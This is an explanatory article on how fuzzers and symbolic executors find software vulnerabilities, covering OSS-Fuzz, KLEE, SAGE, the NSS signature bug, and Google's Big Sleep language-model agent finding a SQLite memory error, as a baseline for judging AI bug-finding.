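# Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution as the Baseline for AI Vulnerability Discovery

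## How fuzzers and symbolic executors find bugs

Fuzzing and symbolic execution let a computer search a program for security vulnerabilities without a person reading the code. A fuzzer runs the program on a very large number of altered inputs and watches for failures. A symbolic executor solves equations to work out which inputs would send the program down a particular path. Researchers proposed symbolic execution in the 1970s, according to Bailey and Nicholas's *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), but it became practical only with much later equation-solving software. Fuzzing has been a mainstream part of security testing since the early 2000s, according to Godefroid's review of the field, *Fuzzing* (2020).

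Language models now find vulnerabilities too. How much a find reflects a new capability depends on the baseline, meaning what people would have found without the model. If a free fuzzer on a rented server would have found the same bug within a week, the find is weak evidence that the model can do anything new.

Estimates of the risk that AI adds depend on the same comparison with older tools, because attackers already have them. If those tools can find the same bugs, a language model still helps attackers by reducing the skill and waiting time they need, but it doesn't give them any new flaws. If they can't, the model adds to the flaws that can be found, and years of fuzzing will not have protected the software against them. Defenders also run fuzzers (Google's OSS-Fuzz runs them continuously on open-source projects for free), so the bugs left in a well-fuzzed program are mostly ones that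 its fuzzers missed. They may have missed a bug because no fuzzer could find it or because nobody had pointed a fuzzer at the right code, and telling which requires some knowledge of how the tools work.

### A short program with one bug

This C function contains a single mistake:

```c
uint8_t table[255];

void parse(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 6) return;
    uint32_t tag = read_u32(data);     /* bytes 0 to 3 */
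    if (tag == 0x4D415031) {           /* the letters "MAP1" */
        uint8_t slot = data[4];
        table[slot] = data[5];
    }
}
```

The function handles files that begin with the four characters MAP1. It takes the fifth byte as a slot number and stores the sixth byte in that slot of a table. The table has 255 slots, numbered 0 to 254, but a byte can hold any value from 0 to 255. If the fifth byte is 255, the function writes one byte past the end of the table, and C does not check for this. A flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not is called a memory-safety bug.

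### The fuzzing loop

Before a fuzzer can test `parse`, somebody has to write a harness, a small program that takes an array of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the code under test. The function or interface that the harness calls is the entry point. The manual for *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer distributed with the LLVM compiler, calls the harness a fuzz target and advises developers to keep it fast, deterministic and narrow, with a separate harness for each file format a library parses. The harness for `parse` is a single line, but a large project can need dozens of harnesses, and the fuzzer never runs code that none of them reaches.

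The fuzzer also needs a corpus, its stored set of inputs. Developers usually start the corpus with a few sample files, called seeds. For a graphics library, these might be small images in each format the library accepts. Good seeds save a lot of work, since a program will reject random bytes at its first check.

Coverage-guided fuzzing then repeats a short cycle. In the version that AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* sets out, for the open-source successor to the fuzzer AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), it comes down to this:

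1. Choose an input from the corpus.
2. Mutate it: flip some bits, add a small number to a value, overwrite bytes with values that often cause trouble, delete or duplicate a block, or join two inputs together.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. Record which parts of the code the run reached. This is its coverage.
5. If the run reached something new, add the mutated input to the corpus; otherwise discard it. Go back to step 1.

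The fuzzer separately saves any input that crashes or hangs the program so that a person can reproduce the failure. AFL++'s developers suggest aiming for more than 500 runs a second and expect most jobs to last days or weeks.

Step 5 provides all of the guidance. The mutations are nearly blind, but progress accumulates because each saved input becomes a starting point for later mutations. *Technical "whitepaper" for afl-fuzz*, a design document that AFL++'s maintainers now mark as outdated, compares blind fuzzing with AFL's feedback-guided fuzzing on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to text files. The experiment started from a dummy text file, which by itself exercised 163 edges (jumps from one block of code to another). Blind fuzzing reached 265 edges and produced the first four bytes of a valid input. In a comparable number of runs, AFL's guided fuzzing reached 2,597 edges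 and produced a well-formed input with four separate chunks.

A smaller example in the libFuzzer manual shows saved inputs accumulating run by run. The test program checks for the characters "HI!" one at a time and crashes if it finds all three. Starting from an empty collection, the fuzzer saved inputs that reached new code at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the last log entry before the crash is for run 1,832. Guessing all three bytes at once would succeed about once in 16.8 million tries.

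`parse` is harder, although its tag is only one byte longer. The program compares all four bytes in one operation, so an input with three correct letters takes the same branch as an input with none, and coverage doesn't show which is closer. A fuzzer that guesses at random needs 2<sup>32</sup> tries on average, about 4.3 billion, which takes five days at 10,000 runs a second and more than three months at 500.

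Fuzzer developers have long known about this obstacle and have several ways around it. The simplest is to supply the constant, either in a seed file that already begins with MAP1 or in a dictionary, a list of useful strings that the fuzzer inserts into its inputs. Another is to split the comparison. AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation* describes a compiler option that turns one 32-bit comparison into a chain of 8-bit ones, so each correct byte opens a new branch, as in the "HI!" program. With 256 possible values per byte, finding all four takes on the order of a thousand tries aimed at the right bytes.

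The third way needs neither prior knowledge nor a changed program. In *REDQUEEN*, Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019) observed that programs often compare input bytes almost exactly as they arrived. Their fuzzer records both sides of each comparison, looks for one side in the input, and replaces it with the other. On LAVA-M, a standard set of programs with planted bugs, it found all but two of the 2,265 bugs that the set's makers had listed. By default, libFuzzer also uses compared values to guide its mutations. A magic constant in front of a bug is therefore a poor explanation for why fuzzers missed it, unless we know those fuzzers ran without any of these aids. Checksums are harder to get past because the correct value changes with every mutation, but developers can disable the check in a special build for fuzzing, and REDQUEEN can patch out such checks and repair the input afterwards.

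Once the fuzzer gets past the tag, it saves the input and only needs to try different values in the fifth byte, one in 256 of which triggers the bug. (A blind fuzzer would have to guess the tag and the slot together, which would take about three and a half years at 10,000 runs a second.) Eventually the function writes a byte past the end of the table, but this may have no visible effect. For example, the byte may land in unused padding between two variables. The program then finishes normally, and the fuzzer discards the input as uninteresting.

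To catch the error, the fuzzer needs an oracle, a mechanism that automatically detects when a run has gone wrong. The crudest oracles are crashes and time limits. Sanitizers compile extra checks into the program that turn silent errors into visible failures. AddressSanitizer, the most common, stops the program as soon as it touches memory outside an allocated object. Others listed by LLVM detect undefined behaviour, such as signed integer overflow, or reads of uninitialised memory. libFuzzer runs many inputs in one process, so without a sanitizer, one input may corrupt memory and the program may crash only several inputs later.

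### Symbolic execution

A symbolic executor treats the six input bytes of `parse` as unknowns, b<sub>0</sub> to b<sub>5</sub>, and computes with them as one would with letters in algebra. According to *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016), the engine keeps three things at each point in the program: the next statement to evaluate, a store that maps each variable to an expression over the unknowns, and a path condition, which is the list of assumptions that must hold for execution to reach that point. The path condition starts as "true".

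The file size is fixed at six bytes, so the first check passes. The engine then stores `tag` as an expression made of b<sub>0</sub> to b<sub>3</sub>. At the comparison, it splits execution into two states. One adds "tag ≠ MAP1" to its path condition and runs to the end of the function. The other adds "tag = MAP1" and continues to the line that writes to the table, where `slot` is b<sub>4</sub>.

To check for an error here, the engine adds "b<sub>4</sub> is greater than 254" to the path condition and passes the resulting formula to a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of conditions or shows that there are none. The solver returns the characters M, A, P, 1, then 255, and any value for the last byte. Those six bytes are a new test case, and running the program on them reproduces the bug. The engine didn't have to try any wrong tags. Most such queries are quick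 to solve. Godefroid reports that in a sample of 130 million constraints from 300 Windows applications, a solver handled about 99% within a second each.

Real programs call the operating system, read from networks and use libraries whose code the engine may not have, and the engine needs a model of each of these interactions. Solvers also struggle with some kinds of arithmetic, including multiplication of unknowns and floating-point numbers. Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") avoids some of these problems by following an actual run. *Zorya* (2025), a paper on a concolic tool for Go programs, describes two states kept side by side, one holding real values and the other the conditions on the input that those values satisfied.

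The input GOOD12 fails the tag check, and the tool records the condition "tag ≠ MAP1". It then negates that condition and asks the solver for an input that fits. In *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008), bytes that play no part in the condition keep their old values, so the next input is MAP112. This input passes the tag check. Its fifth byte is the character "1", stored as 49, and slot 49 exists, so the write is harmless.

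At this point every line of `parse` has run and no branch remains to flip, so a tool that flipped only the program's own branches would stop without finding the bug. To find it, a tool must also treat the memory access as a condition and check whether `slot` could exceed 254 on the path it has just followed.

Following a real run also helps when the tool cannot reason about a piece of code, because the tool can use the value that the code returned during the run. This makes the analysis somewhat less accurate, and inputs that the solver built for one path sometimes take a different one. Baldoni and colleagues cite a rate above 60% for these mismatches in SAGE, the Microsoft tool that Godefroid, Levin and Molnar built.

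### Path explosion

`parse` has three paths. Each further check that depends on the input can double that number, and 40 independent checks in a row give 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion paths. At a thousand paths per second, a symbolic executor would take about 35 years to explore them all. Forty checks is not many, and Bailey and Nicholas note that independent checks on successive input bytes are common in file parsers, device drivers and embedded systems. Loops can be worse, because when the input sets the number of repetitions, each possible count is a separate path.

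Symbolic executors must therefore take shortcuts. They may cap the number of times they follow a loop, merge similar states, or explore the most promising branches first. Each shortcut can miss bugs; a loop cap, for example, misses any bug that appears only after more repetitions than the cap allows. Early documentation for AFL described symbolic methods as promising in experiments but too slow and unreliable to replace "dumb" fuzzing. Many later tools combine the two. The fuzzer does most of the exploring, and when it stops finding new code, a concolic executor solves for an input that gets past the branch blocking it.

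A coverage-guided fuzzer avoids path explosion by not tracking paths. Forty checks have only 80 outcomes in total, and the fuzzer records which of those it has seen, not which combinations. AFL also sorts the number of times each edge ran into coarse groups, so 47 repetitions of a loop count the same as 48. Recording so little lets fuzzing scale to programs with millions of lines, but it also leaves some bugs hidden in code that fuzzers have run for years.

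The paper by Godefroid, Levin and Molnar illustrates the trade-off with a program that compares each of four input bytes with the corresponding letter of "bad!" and fails if at least three match. Five of its 16 paths are faulty, and a concolic search starting from the word "good" can reach the first of them on its eighth run. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves an input the first time each letter matches. It discards an input that matches two letters already matched separately, because that input reaches no new edge. With only four letters, the fuzzer will soon find a failing input by chance, but in a larger program it may not.

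In *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing*, a talk from the security team for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Smith (2023) described a bug from 2016. After a JavaScript engine began copying part of an array, a callback in the script shrank the array, and the engine kept using the old length. Triggering the bug requires a callback, a shrinking array and a copy operation in the right arrangement. Smith pointed out that coverage feedback rewards a fuzzer for finding each of the three, but not for combining them.

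### Three conditions for an automatic find

A fuzzer or symbolic executor finds a bug only if it runs the faulty code, triggers the bad state there, and has an oracle that detects it. A fuzzer can miss the bug in `parse` at each of these stages. If no harness calls the function, or every input fails the tag check, the faulty line never runs. If the inputs carry the right tag but only slots from 0 to 254, a coverage report will show every line of the function as tested even though no input has triggered the bug. Godefroid notes that running every statement is necessary but not sufficient for finding all the bugs. If slot 255 does come up in a build without a sanitizer, the program may well finish without reporting an error.

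These failures differ in how much they show about the tools' limits. Someone can often fix the first in an afternoon by writing a harness, so a language model that finds a bug in code nobody had fuzzed has not necessarily found one that fuzzing would miss. Better seeds, more computing time or a solver may or may not fix the second, so most disagreements about whether a fuzzer could have found a particular bug are likely to involve this kind of failure. The baseline also depends on whether one counts the fuzzing a project actually did or the fuzzing an expert could have done.

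A missing oracle is a different problem for logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it was meant to keep, often without crashing. Suppose the designers of the MAP1 format had decided that files from strangers may write only to slots below 100, but the programmer forgot to check. A stranger's file that writes to slot 150 stays inside the table, so there is no memory error for AddressSanitizer to report, and the fuzzer can produce many such files without flagging any. A symbolic executor can't detect the violation either, because nobody has given it the rule.

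A developer who knows an invariant (a condition that should always hold at a given point in the program) can write it into the code as an assertion, a check that stops the run when the condition fails. Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that implement the same format and treats any disagreement as a sign of a bug. Both techniques let a fuzzer detect logic bugs, but only if somebody has thought of the invariant or built a second implementation. Godefroid credits human security testers with finding design flaws that automated tools can't find.

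A language-model agent, meaning a model that can open files, run commands and act on the results, starts by reading the source code. It forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong and writes a test to check it. In `parse` it would find a table of 255 slots and an index that can reach 255, write a six-byte file, compile the program with AddressSanitizer and run it on that file. The size of the tag doesn't matter, because the agent copies the constant from the code. The agent also doesn't have to enumerate paths, but it can misread them and report a flaw that an earlier check rules out, so the test is important. For memory-safety bugs, the agent usually relies on the same sanitizers as a fuzzer. For a logic bug, it may find the rule in a comment or a specification and notice that the code breaks it. It can then write an assertion for the rule, but a person may still have to decide whether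 it interpreted the rule correctly.

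## What existing tools had found before language models

Many fuzzers of the early 2000s mutated inputs without checking which code each one reached. Using code coverage to guide mutation became popular around 2014, after the security researcher Michal Zalewski released AFL. One of AFL's best-known early results came from SQLite, a small database engine used inside browsers and many other programs, with a reputation for thorough testing. *Several issues in SQLite* (Zalewski, 2015) lists around 22 bugs in its query parser, the code that reads database commands. Setup took about 30 minutes, not counting the fuzzer's running time.

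Zalewski singled out three of the 22, all memory errors: a read of uninitialised memory, a faulty release of memory and a write past the end of a buffer. The other 19 seemed less interesting because they needed privileged commands, only crashed the program or corrupted unimportant data. SQLite's developers also asked for any assertion failures in debug builds, which are compiled with extra internal checks. Zalewski sent them around 50 to 60, according to a message that Walton (2015) quoted on the Full Disclosure mailing list.

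SQLite's documentation describes most of what AFL found as assertions that failed under obscure circumstances. Many of these faults might have gone unnoticed in an ordinary build, which lacks the developers' assertions to reveal them.

### The OSS-Fuzz record

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016. Developers of participating projects supply harnesses and build instructions, and Google's machines regularly rebuild the programs and fuzz them. When a run fails, the service checks whether the bug is new, shrinks the failing input, searches the project's history for the change that introduced the bug, and files a report. The report normally becomes public 30 days after a fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first.

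*OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reported that after five months the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential vulnerabilities, in 47 projects. By May 2025, according to its project page, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Very little of this record depends on language models. When Google announced 26 vulnerabilities found with AI-written harnesses in November 2024, the service's total already exceeded 11,000 vulnerabilities.

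The most detailed breakdown comes from an older study, *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021), which analysed 23,907 reports from 316 projects, filed between May 2016 and October 2020.

| Kind of bug | Share of the 23,907 bugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly stops or slows the program | 52% | timeouts, exhausted memory, use of a null pointer |
| Unintended program logic | 23% | integer overflow, failed assertions, division by zero |
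| Unsafe reads of memory | 14% | reading past a buffer, reading uninitialised memory |
| Writes past the end of a buffer | 2% | the kind of bug in `parse` |

The remaining 9% fall outside these groups. The mix of bug types depends as much on what the fuzzers' oracles can detect as on the software itself. Failed assertions, the closest thing in the data to logic bugs, make up 7% of the total.

Few of these bugs entered the CVE list, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 OSS-Fuzz reports to CVE entries. Some links were probably missing, and many of the bugs weren't vulnerabilities, but the gap between bugs found and CVE entries is still very large. A comparison that counted only CVEs would leave out most of the bugs fuzzers had found.

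Among the bugs whose origin Ding and Le Goues could date, fuzzers found half within five days of the faulty change. The median was longer for timeouts (32 days) and integer overflows (12 days). These medians cover only bugs that the fuzzers eventually found, so they don't measure how long the others will last. Discovery was also uneven, with bursts of new bugs after long quiet periods.

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects, most of which had one session a day. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects, and the second found one in 20%. By the 26th session the share had fallen below 5%, and it then settled around a median of 2.19%.

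The bugs that fuzzers still find are mostly new ones. Shirai and colleagues cite earlier research which found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of fuzzing bugs, and their own data are consistent with this. Coverage had changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 39% of the rest, and they attribute the decreases largely to substantial changes in the code. A project that has been in OSS-Fuzz for years therefore gets good protection against new mistakes of the kinds its harnesses can reach. Its older bugs are mostly ones that the same harnesses have repeatedly missed.

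Kernels, the core programs of operating systems, need a different sort of input because they respond to system calls, the requests a program makes to open a file or send data. Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, therefore mutates sequences of system calls, using descriptions of the arguments each call accepts. An automated service called syzbot runs syzkaller continuously and reports failures to developers.

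Ding and Le Goues cite a study of 2,269 bugs that syzbot found in Linux and three BSD operating systems. Failed debug checks, failed assertions and uses of freed memory were among the most common types. Linux developers took a median of 38 days to fix a bug, compared with 5.3 days for OSS-Fuzz projects. Kernel failures can be hard to reproduce, partly because they may depend on the timing of concurrent tasks. Another team fuzzed enterprise Linux kernels and found 132 bugs but could reproduce only 41.

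### KLEE, SAGE and Mayhem

Symbolic execution has a shorter record, and most of its landmark results date from before 2017. In *KLEE* (2008), Cadar, Dunbar and Engler presented a symbolic executor they had run on all 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, the collection that includes basic Unix commands such as `ls` and `sort`. KLEE explores branches and checks for errors with a solver, as in the `parse` example. It also models the file system and can make a system call fail to test how the program handles the failure.

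The person running KLEE chooses how large the unknown inputs may be. For `tr`, a 169-line program that replaces or deletes characters, Cadar and colleagues allowed up to three short arguments, 2,000 bytes of standard input, and one 2,000-byte file. In two minutes KLEE generated 37 tests that covered every executable statement, and it found a buffer overflow.

In about 89 hours, KLEE covered 84.5% of the lines in the Coreutils programs, excluding shared library code. The developers' own tests, written over 15 years, covered 67.7%. KLEE also found ten fatal errors in Coreutils, three of which had gone unnoticed for more than 15 years. In all, Cadar and colleagues tested 452 programs and found 56 serious bugs. They also used KLEE for differential testing, comparing Coreutils commands with their counterparts in another collection, and found errors that caused no crash.

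These results were impressive for such heavily used code, but the programs averaged only about 950 lines each. Microsoft's SAGE, the concolic tool from the earlier "bad!" example, worked on complete Windows applications and analysed their machine code directly. Because symbolic analysis was slow, SAGE negated each condition from a run in turn, so that a single analysis could produce thousands of new tests.

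SAGE had an early success with a vulnerability in the code that reads animated cursor files, which Microsoft patched in 2007. Godefroid and colleagues noted that extensive blackbox fuzzing, which has no coverage feedback, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, had both missed the bug. SAGE started from a valid cursor file, without any information about the format, and took 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 tests to produce a file that triggered the bug.

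*Billions and Billions of Constraints*, by Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, describes how Microsoft ran SAGE on hundreds of Windows applications from 2007 to 2013, using more than 500 machine-years of computing. It credits SAGE with a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so its other tools had already had a chance to find those bugs. But those tools were mainly blackbox fuzzers and static analysers, and AFL did not exist yet, so we can't tell from this figure how much SAGE would add to a modern coverage-guided fuzzer.

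The best-known public test was the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held in Las Vegas in August 2016. More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and seven reached the final. For nearly twelve hours, their systems had to find flaws in specially written programs and protect their own copies without human help. The programs ran on a simplified platform that lacked much of the complexity of a real operating system.

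DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, as the winner of its Cyber Grand Challenge. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* identifies the symbolic executor as Mayhem's core. According to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, one task recreated the flaw that let the SQL Slammer worm spread across the internet in 2003, and six of the seven competing systems patched it.

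Mayhem's win is weak evidence of how well it found bugs, because the score also depended on defending programs and keeping them working. fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, used the contest data to point out that Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds and still finished first. The contest did show that a machine could handle the whole process from finding a flaw to patching it, at least on small programs written for the contest.

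### Why symbolic execution became a helper

SAGE ran about one test every 3.6 seconds in its search for the cursor bug. In the same 7 hours 36 minutes, a fuzzer running 500 tests a second would have tried about 13.7 million inputs. To match that fuzzer, SAGE needed each test to be as useful as nearly 1,800 mutated inputs. A solved input can easily be that useful when a program compares four bytes at once, as `parse` does. But fuzzers such as REDQUEEN now get past many such comparisons without a solver, which has removed some of the best opportunities for symbolic execution.

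Memory and constraint solving also limit symbolic execution. Cadar and colleagues gave KLEE one gigabyte of memory for each Coreutils program, and the number of unfinished states it held peaked at 51,385 on average. Constraint solving almost always took the largest share of the running time. For `sort`, they had to shrink a large buffer in the source code because the solver couldn't handle it.

Developers responded with hybrid tools that call the solver only when the fuzzer is stuck. One such tool, described in *Driller* (2016), found as many vulnerabilities in the same time as the top-scoring team in the Cyber Grand Challenge's qualifying round, across 126 programs from that round.

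Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes a related system, which passed inputs back and forth between a fuzzer and two symbolic executors and kept a small set of inputs that together covered the most branches. OSS-Fuzz relies on fuzzing, and its project page lists libFuzzer, AFL++ and Honggfuzz as its engines. The baseline for a language model to beat on most open-source projects is therefore coverage-guided fuzzing with sanitizers, with little or no help from a solver.

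### Why more machines find few new bugs

If fuzzing stops finding bugs in a program, its developers could rent more machines. In *On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how much this helps by fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs with libFuzzer and AFL for more than four CPU-years. Each additional bug found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor. However, twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time.

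Their explanation starts with a simple blackbox fuzzer that picks inputs at random. If each input triggers bug i with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the chance that n inputs all miss it is (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. The expected number of bugs found is therefore:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>]

The sum is over all bugs in the program. Common bugs soon contribute almost their full value of 1, so further gains have to come from rarer ones.

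Suppose one machine triggers the most common bug about once a day, the second most common about once every two days, the third about once every four days, and so on. The table counts a bug as found within a day if the machine takes a day or less on average to trigger it.

| Machines | Bugs found within a day | Average wait for the sixth bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 days |
| 2 | 2 | 16 days |
| 32 | 6 | 1 day |
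| 1,024 | 11 | 45 minutes |

Going from one machine to two finds one more bug, but starting from 1,024 machines, finding one more takes another 1,024. Doubling the number of machines still halves the wait for the sixth bug.

The experiments showed a similar pattern, although real bugs don't come in such a neat series. Across 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, each doubling of the number of machines found roughly the same number of extra vulnerabilities. With 512 machines, libFuzzer would need under a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours 40 minutes. For some programs, adding machines gave even worse returns. In 45 minutes of fuzzing Wireshark, a tool for analysing network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code than eight.

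Böhme and Falk estimated the results for 512 machines by rescaling the times from single-machine runs. This leaves out the overhead of coordinating many machines, so the estimates are somewhat optimistic. Most of the runs lasted six hours, far less than the years a project spends in OSS-Fuzz. In a three-month run on the XML library libxml2, the returns jumped partway through, then settled into a new straight line.

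The result also assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. A better harness or new seeds can change the probabilities and make a bug that was practically out of reach easy to find. Alex Gaynor and Paul Kehrer saw this when they added the image library ImageMagick to OSS-Fuzz in December 2017 and its relative GraphicsMagick two months later. Both libraries had already been widely fuzzed and audited, and one person experienced in fuzzing had observed that the easy bugs were gone. Gaynor reports in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* that OSS-Fuzz still found security issues within hours of each addition, and eventually more than 425 in total.

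When a language model finds a bug in a program that fuzzers have tested for years, a little more computing time with the same fuzzing setup probably wouldn't have found it, but a different harness might have.

### A simple bug in well-fuzzed code

In 2021 Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, found a bug of this kind in NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library. NSS verifies the digital signatures on certificates, which prove the identity of websites and people. To verify a signature, NSS copied it into a 2,048-byte buffer without checking that it would fit, so a longer signature overwrote whatever came next in memory.

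The bug, CVE-2021-43527, didn't affect Firefox, but Mozilla (2021) rated it critical and warned that it was likely to affect other programs that use NSS to handle signatures, such as email clients and PDF viewers. The original code dated from 2003 and became exploitable after a change in 2012. In 2017 developers repeated the mistake when they added support for another type of signature.

Existing tools had many chances to find the bug. Ormandy (2021) recounts that NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz, and that Mozilla also fuzzed it separately with libFuzzer. Mozilla had an extensive test suite and built NSS every night with AddressSanitizer, which would easily have caught the overflow if a test had triggered it. A commercial static analyser had been checking the code since at least 2008. A correctly formatted input with an oversized signature was enough to reach the bug, without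 a checksum or any complicated sequence of events.

Ormandy traced the failure to the way Mozilla had set up the fuzzing. NSS is made of separate components, and each harness tested one of them:

- The harness for QuickDER, the component that decodes certificates and similar data, turned the fuzzer's bytes into objects and then threw them away. It may well have produced an oversized key, but it never used one to verify a signature.
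- The harnesses for TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, did run the verification code. However, they used fixed certificates and let the fuzzer change only the TLS messages, so the signature was always a normal size.

Fuzzed inputs were also limited to 10,000 bytes. Ormandy recommended raising the limit to 16,777,215 bytes, the size of the largest certificate a TLS server can present. The low limit was a weakness but probably wasn't decisive, since an oversized signature and its matching key could fit within 10,000 bytes. The larger problem was that no harness passed a varying signature to the verification code.

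Coverage reports hid this gap because OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all the NSS harnesses. The vulnerable code appeared thoroughly tested because the TLS harnesses ran it constantly, but those harnesses could never produce an input that triggered the vulnerability. Ormandy recommended reporting coverage separately for each harness and making the QuickDER harness use the objects it decoded.

Ormandy found the bug with an experimental fuzzer that tracked which code had run and which functions had called one another. It could also cut pieces out of certificates and recombine them. But Ormandy doubted that these features were the reason it found the bug, and saw no reason why rudimentary fuzzing couldn't have found it earlier. If a language model had found this critical, roughly 18-year-old flaw in 2021, the discovery would have looked like evidence of a new capability, even though a better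 fuzzing harness would probably have been enough to find it.

### Bugs that survive years of fuzzing

The evidence on bugs that survive fuzzing consists mostly of individual cases, which can show why fuzzers miss bugs but not how often each reason applies. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* examines several cases from open-source projects. In December 2024, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in the multimedia framework GStreamer, which had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years. GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which together covered around 19% of its code, while the cryptography library OpenSSL had 139 harnesses.

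Poppler, a library that displays PDF files, appeared better tested, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, still had a bug that let attackers take over a computer. The bug was in another library, DjVuLibre, which Evince included by default but the OSS-Fuzz build left out. In the image library Exiv2, vulnerabilities remained in the code that writes image data because researchers tend to concentrate on the code that reads it.

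Harnesses can also fall behind as a project grows. Shirai and colleagues found that the cryptography library Mbed TLS kept adding code over 2,247 coverage reports, while the number of lines its fuzzers ran barely changed. They also cite an analysis in which harness design accounted for 61.7% of the obstacles that stopped fuzzers from reaching new code. The analysis counted obstacles, not bugs, but it suggests that better harnesses could let fuzzers reach much of what they miss.

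A fuzzer can cover a piece of code without finding the bug in it. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran a web server function 1,910 times without discovering that it divides by zero when one field in the request equals 4,312. Recording compared values, the technique that gets fuzzers past magic constants, doesn't help here because the program never compares the field with anything. One libFuzzer mode can track the values used in divisions, but users have to turn it on.

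Fuzzers limit input size and run time to stay fast, so they can miss bugs that need large inputs or long runs. AFL caps inputs at 1 MB, but one integer overflow in libxml2 needs more than 2 GB. Fuzzers also usually stop a run after well under a second. A bug in Poppler appears only after a 32-bit counter has gone through all of its roughly 4.3 billion values, and the test that demonstrated it took 12 hours. GitHub knows of no effective fuzzing strategy for such bugs and recommends static analysis, concolic testing or reading the code by hand.

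## Big Sleep and the SQLite bug of 2024

In mid-2023, Google's Project Zero began building a system that would let a language model do some of the slow work of reading code. Glazunov and Brand (2024) presented it as Project Naptime, a joking reference to researchers napping while it did their jobs. They hoped it would eventually find "unfuzzable" vulnerabilities, which existing automated tools miss.

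Naptime gave the model four tools that imitate a human researcher's working setup:

- The code browser shows the source of any function or variable and lists the places that refer to it.
- The Python interpreter does exact calculations and builds complicated test inputs.
- The debugger runs the target program, compiled with AddressSanitizer, and can pause it so that the model can inspect values.
- The reporter lets the model give up or declare success. If it declares success, a separate controller checks whether the program really crashed.

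Because of that check, a plausible description of a flaw didn't count as a find. The researchers also ran the model several times from scratch because it was inefficient at considering several hypotheses in a single run. On the buffer-overflow exercises in Meta's CyberSecEval 2 security tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's own trial and 1.00 with Naptime's tools and ten attempts. But these exercises were small programs that always contained a bug, and Glazunov and Brand stressed that much of real security research is finding the right place to look.

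### Starting from a commit

In variant analysis, a researcher starts from a known bug and searches for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. By late 2024, Google Project Zero's Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and Project Zero gave two reasons for focusing it on variants. First, attackers kept exploiting new variants of bugs that developers had already patched, so fuzzing evidently wasn't catching them. Second, a known bug gave the model a concrete theory to start from, which suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search.

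The Big Sleep team chose SQLite for its first extensive trial on real software. Team Atlanta had found a less serious bug in SQLite earlier that year, during DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The Big Sleep team collected recent commits, which are recorded changes to the code, and removed the trivial ones. It gave the agent a commit's description and changed lines, then asked it to search the current code for related problems that the developers might not have fixed.

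One run of Big Sleep, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an exploitable memory error in SQLite. The team reported it in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the error reached an official release. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software.

### A row identifier mistaken for a column

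The bug was in `generate_series`, an extension that produces a sequence of numbers and lets a query treat them as rows of a table. Before running such a query, SQLite calls `seriesBestIndex` to work out which of the query's conditions could speed it up.

Each condition includes the number of the column it applies to. For the columns that hold the start, stop and step of the sequence, the function subtracts 1 from that number and uses the result as a position in a small array. A condition can also apply to the row identifier, a number SQLite attaches to each row. The identifier isn't an ordinary column, so SQLite gives it the special column number −1.

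| Condition applies to | Column number | Position in the array |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| Stop | 2 | 1 |
| Step | 3 | 2 |
| Row identifier | −1 | −2 |

The function didn't check for the special value, so it wrote to position −2, eight bytes before the start of the array. In the release build that the team tested, the write corrupted a pointer that the function was about to use. In debug builds, an assertion that the position must be between 0 and 2 stopped the program before the write.

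Glazunov's bug report, *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow* (2024), adds that the impact was limited. SQLite's command-line program includes `generate_series` by default, but the library that other programs embed doesn't.

The bug was also less than two months old when Big Sleep found it, whereas the NSS flaw had been in the code for years while fuzzers ran. Debian's copy of *series.c* comes from the previous release, where the function skipped every column numbered below 1. That rule was meant for column 0, which holds the generated numbers, but it also excluded column −1, the row identifier. According to a comment in SQLite's later version of the file, developers extended the function on 22 August 2024 to use conditions on column 0. The later version checks only for column 0, so the row identifier reaches the subtraction.

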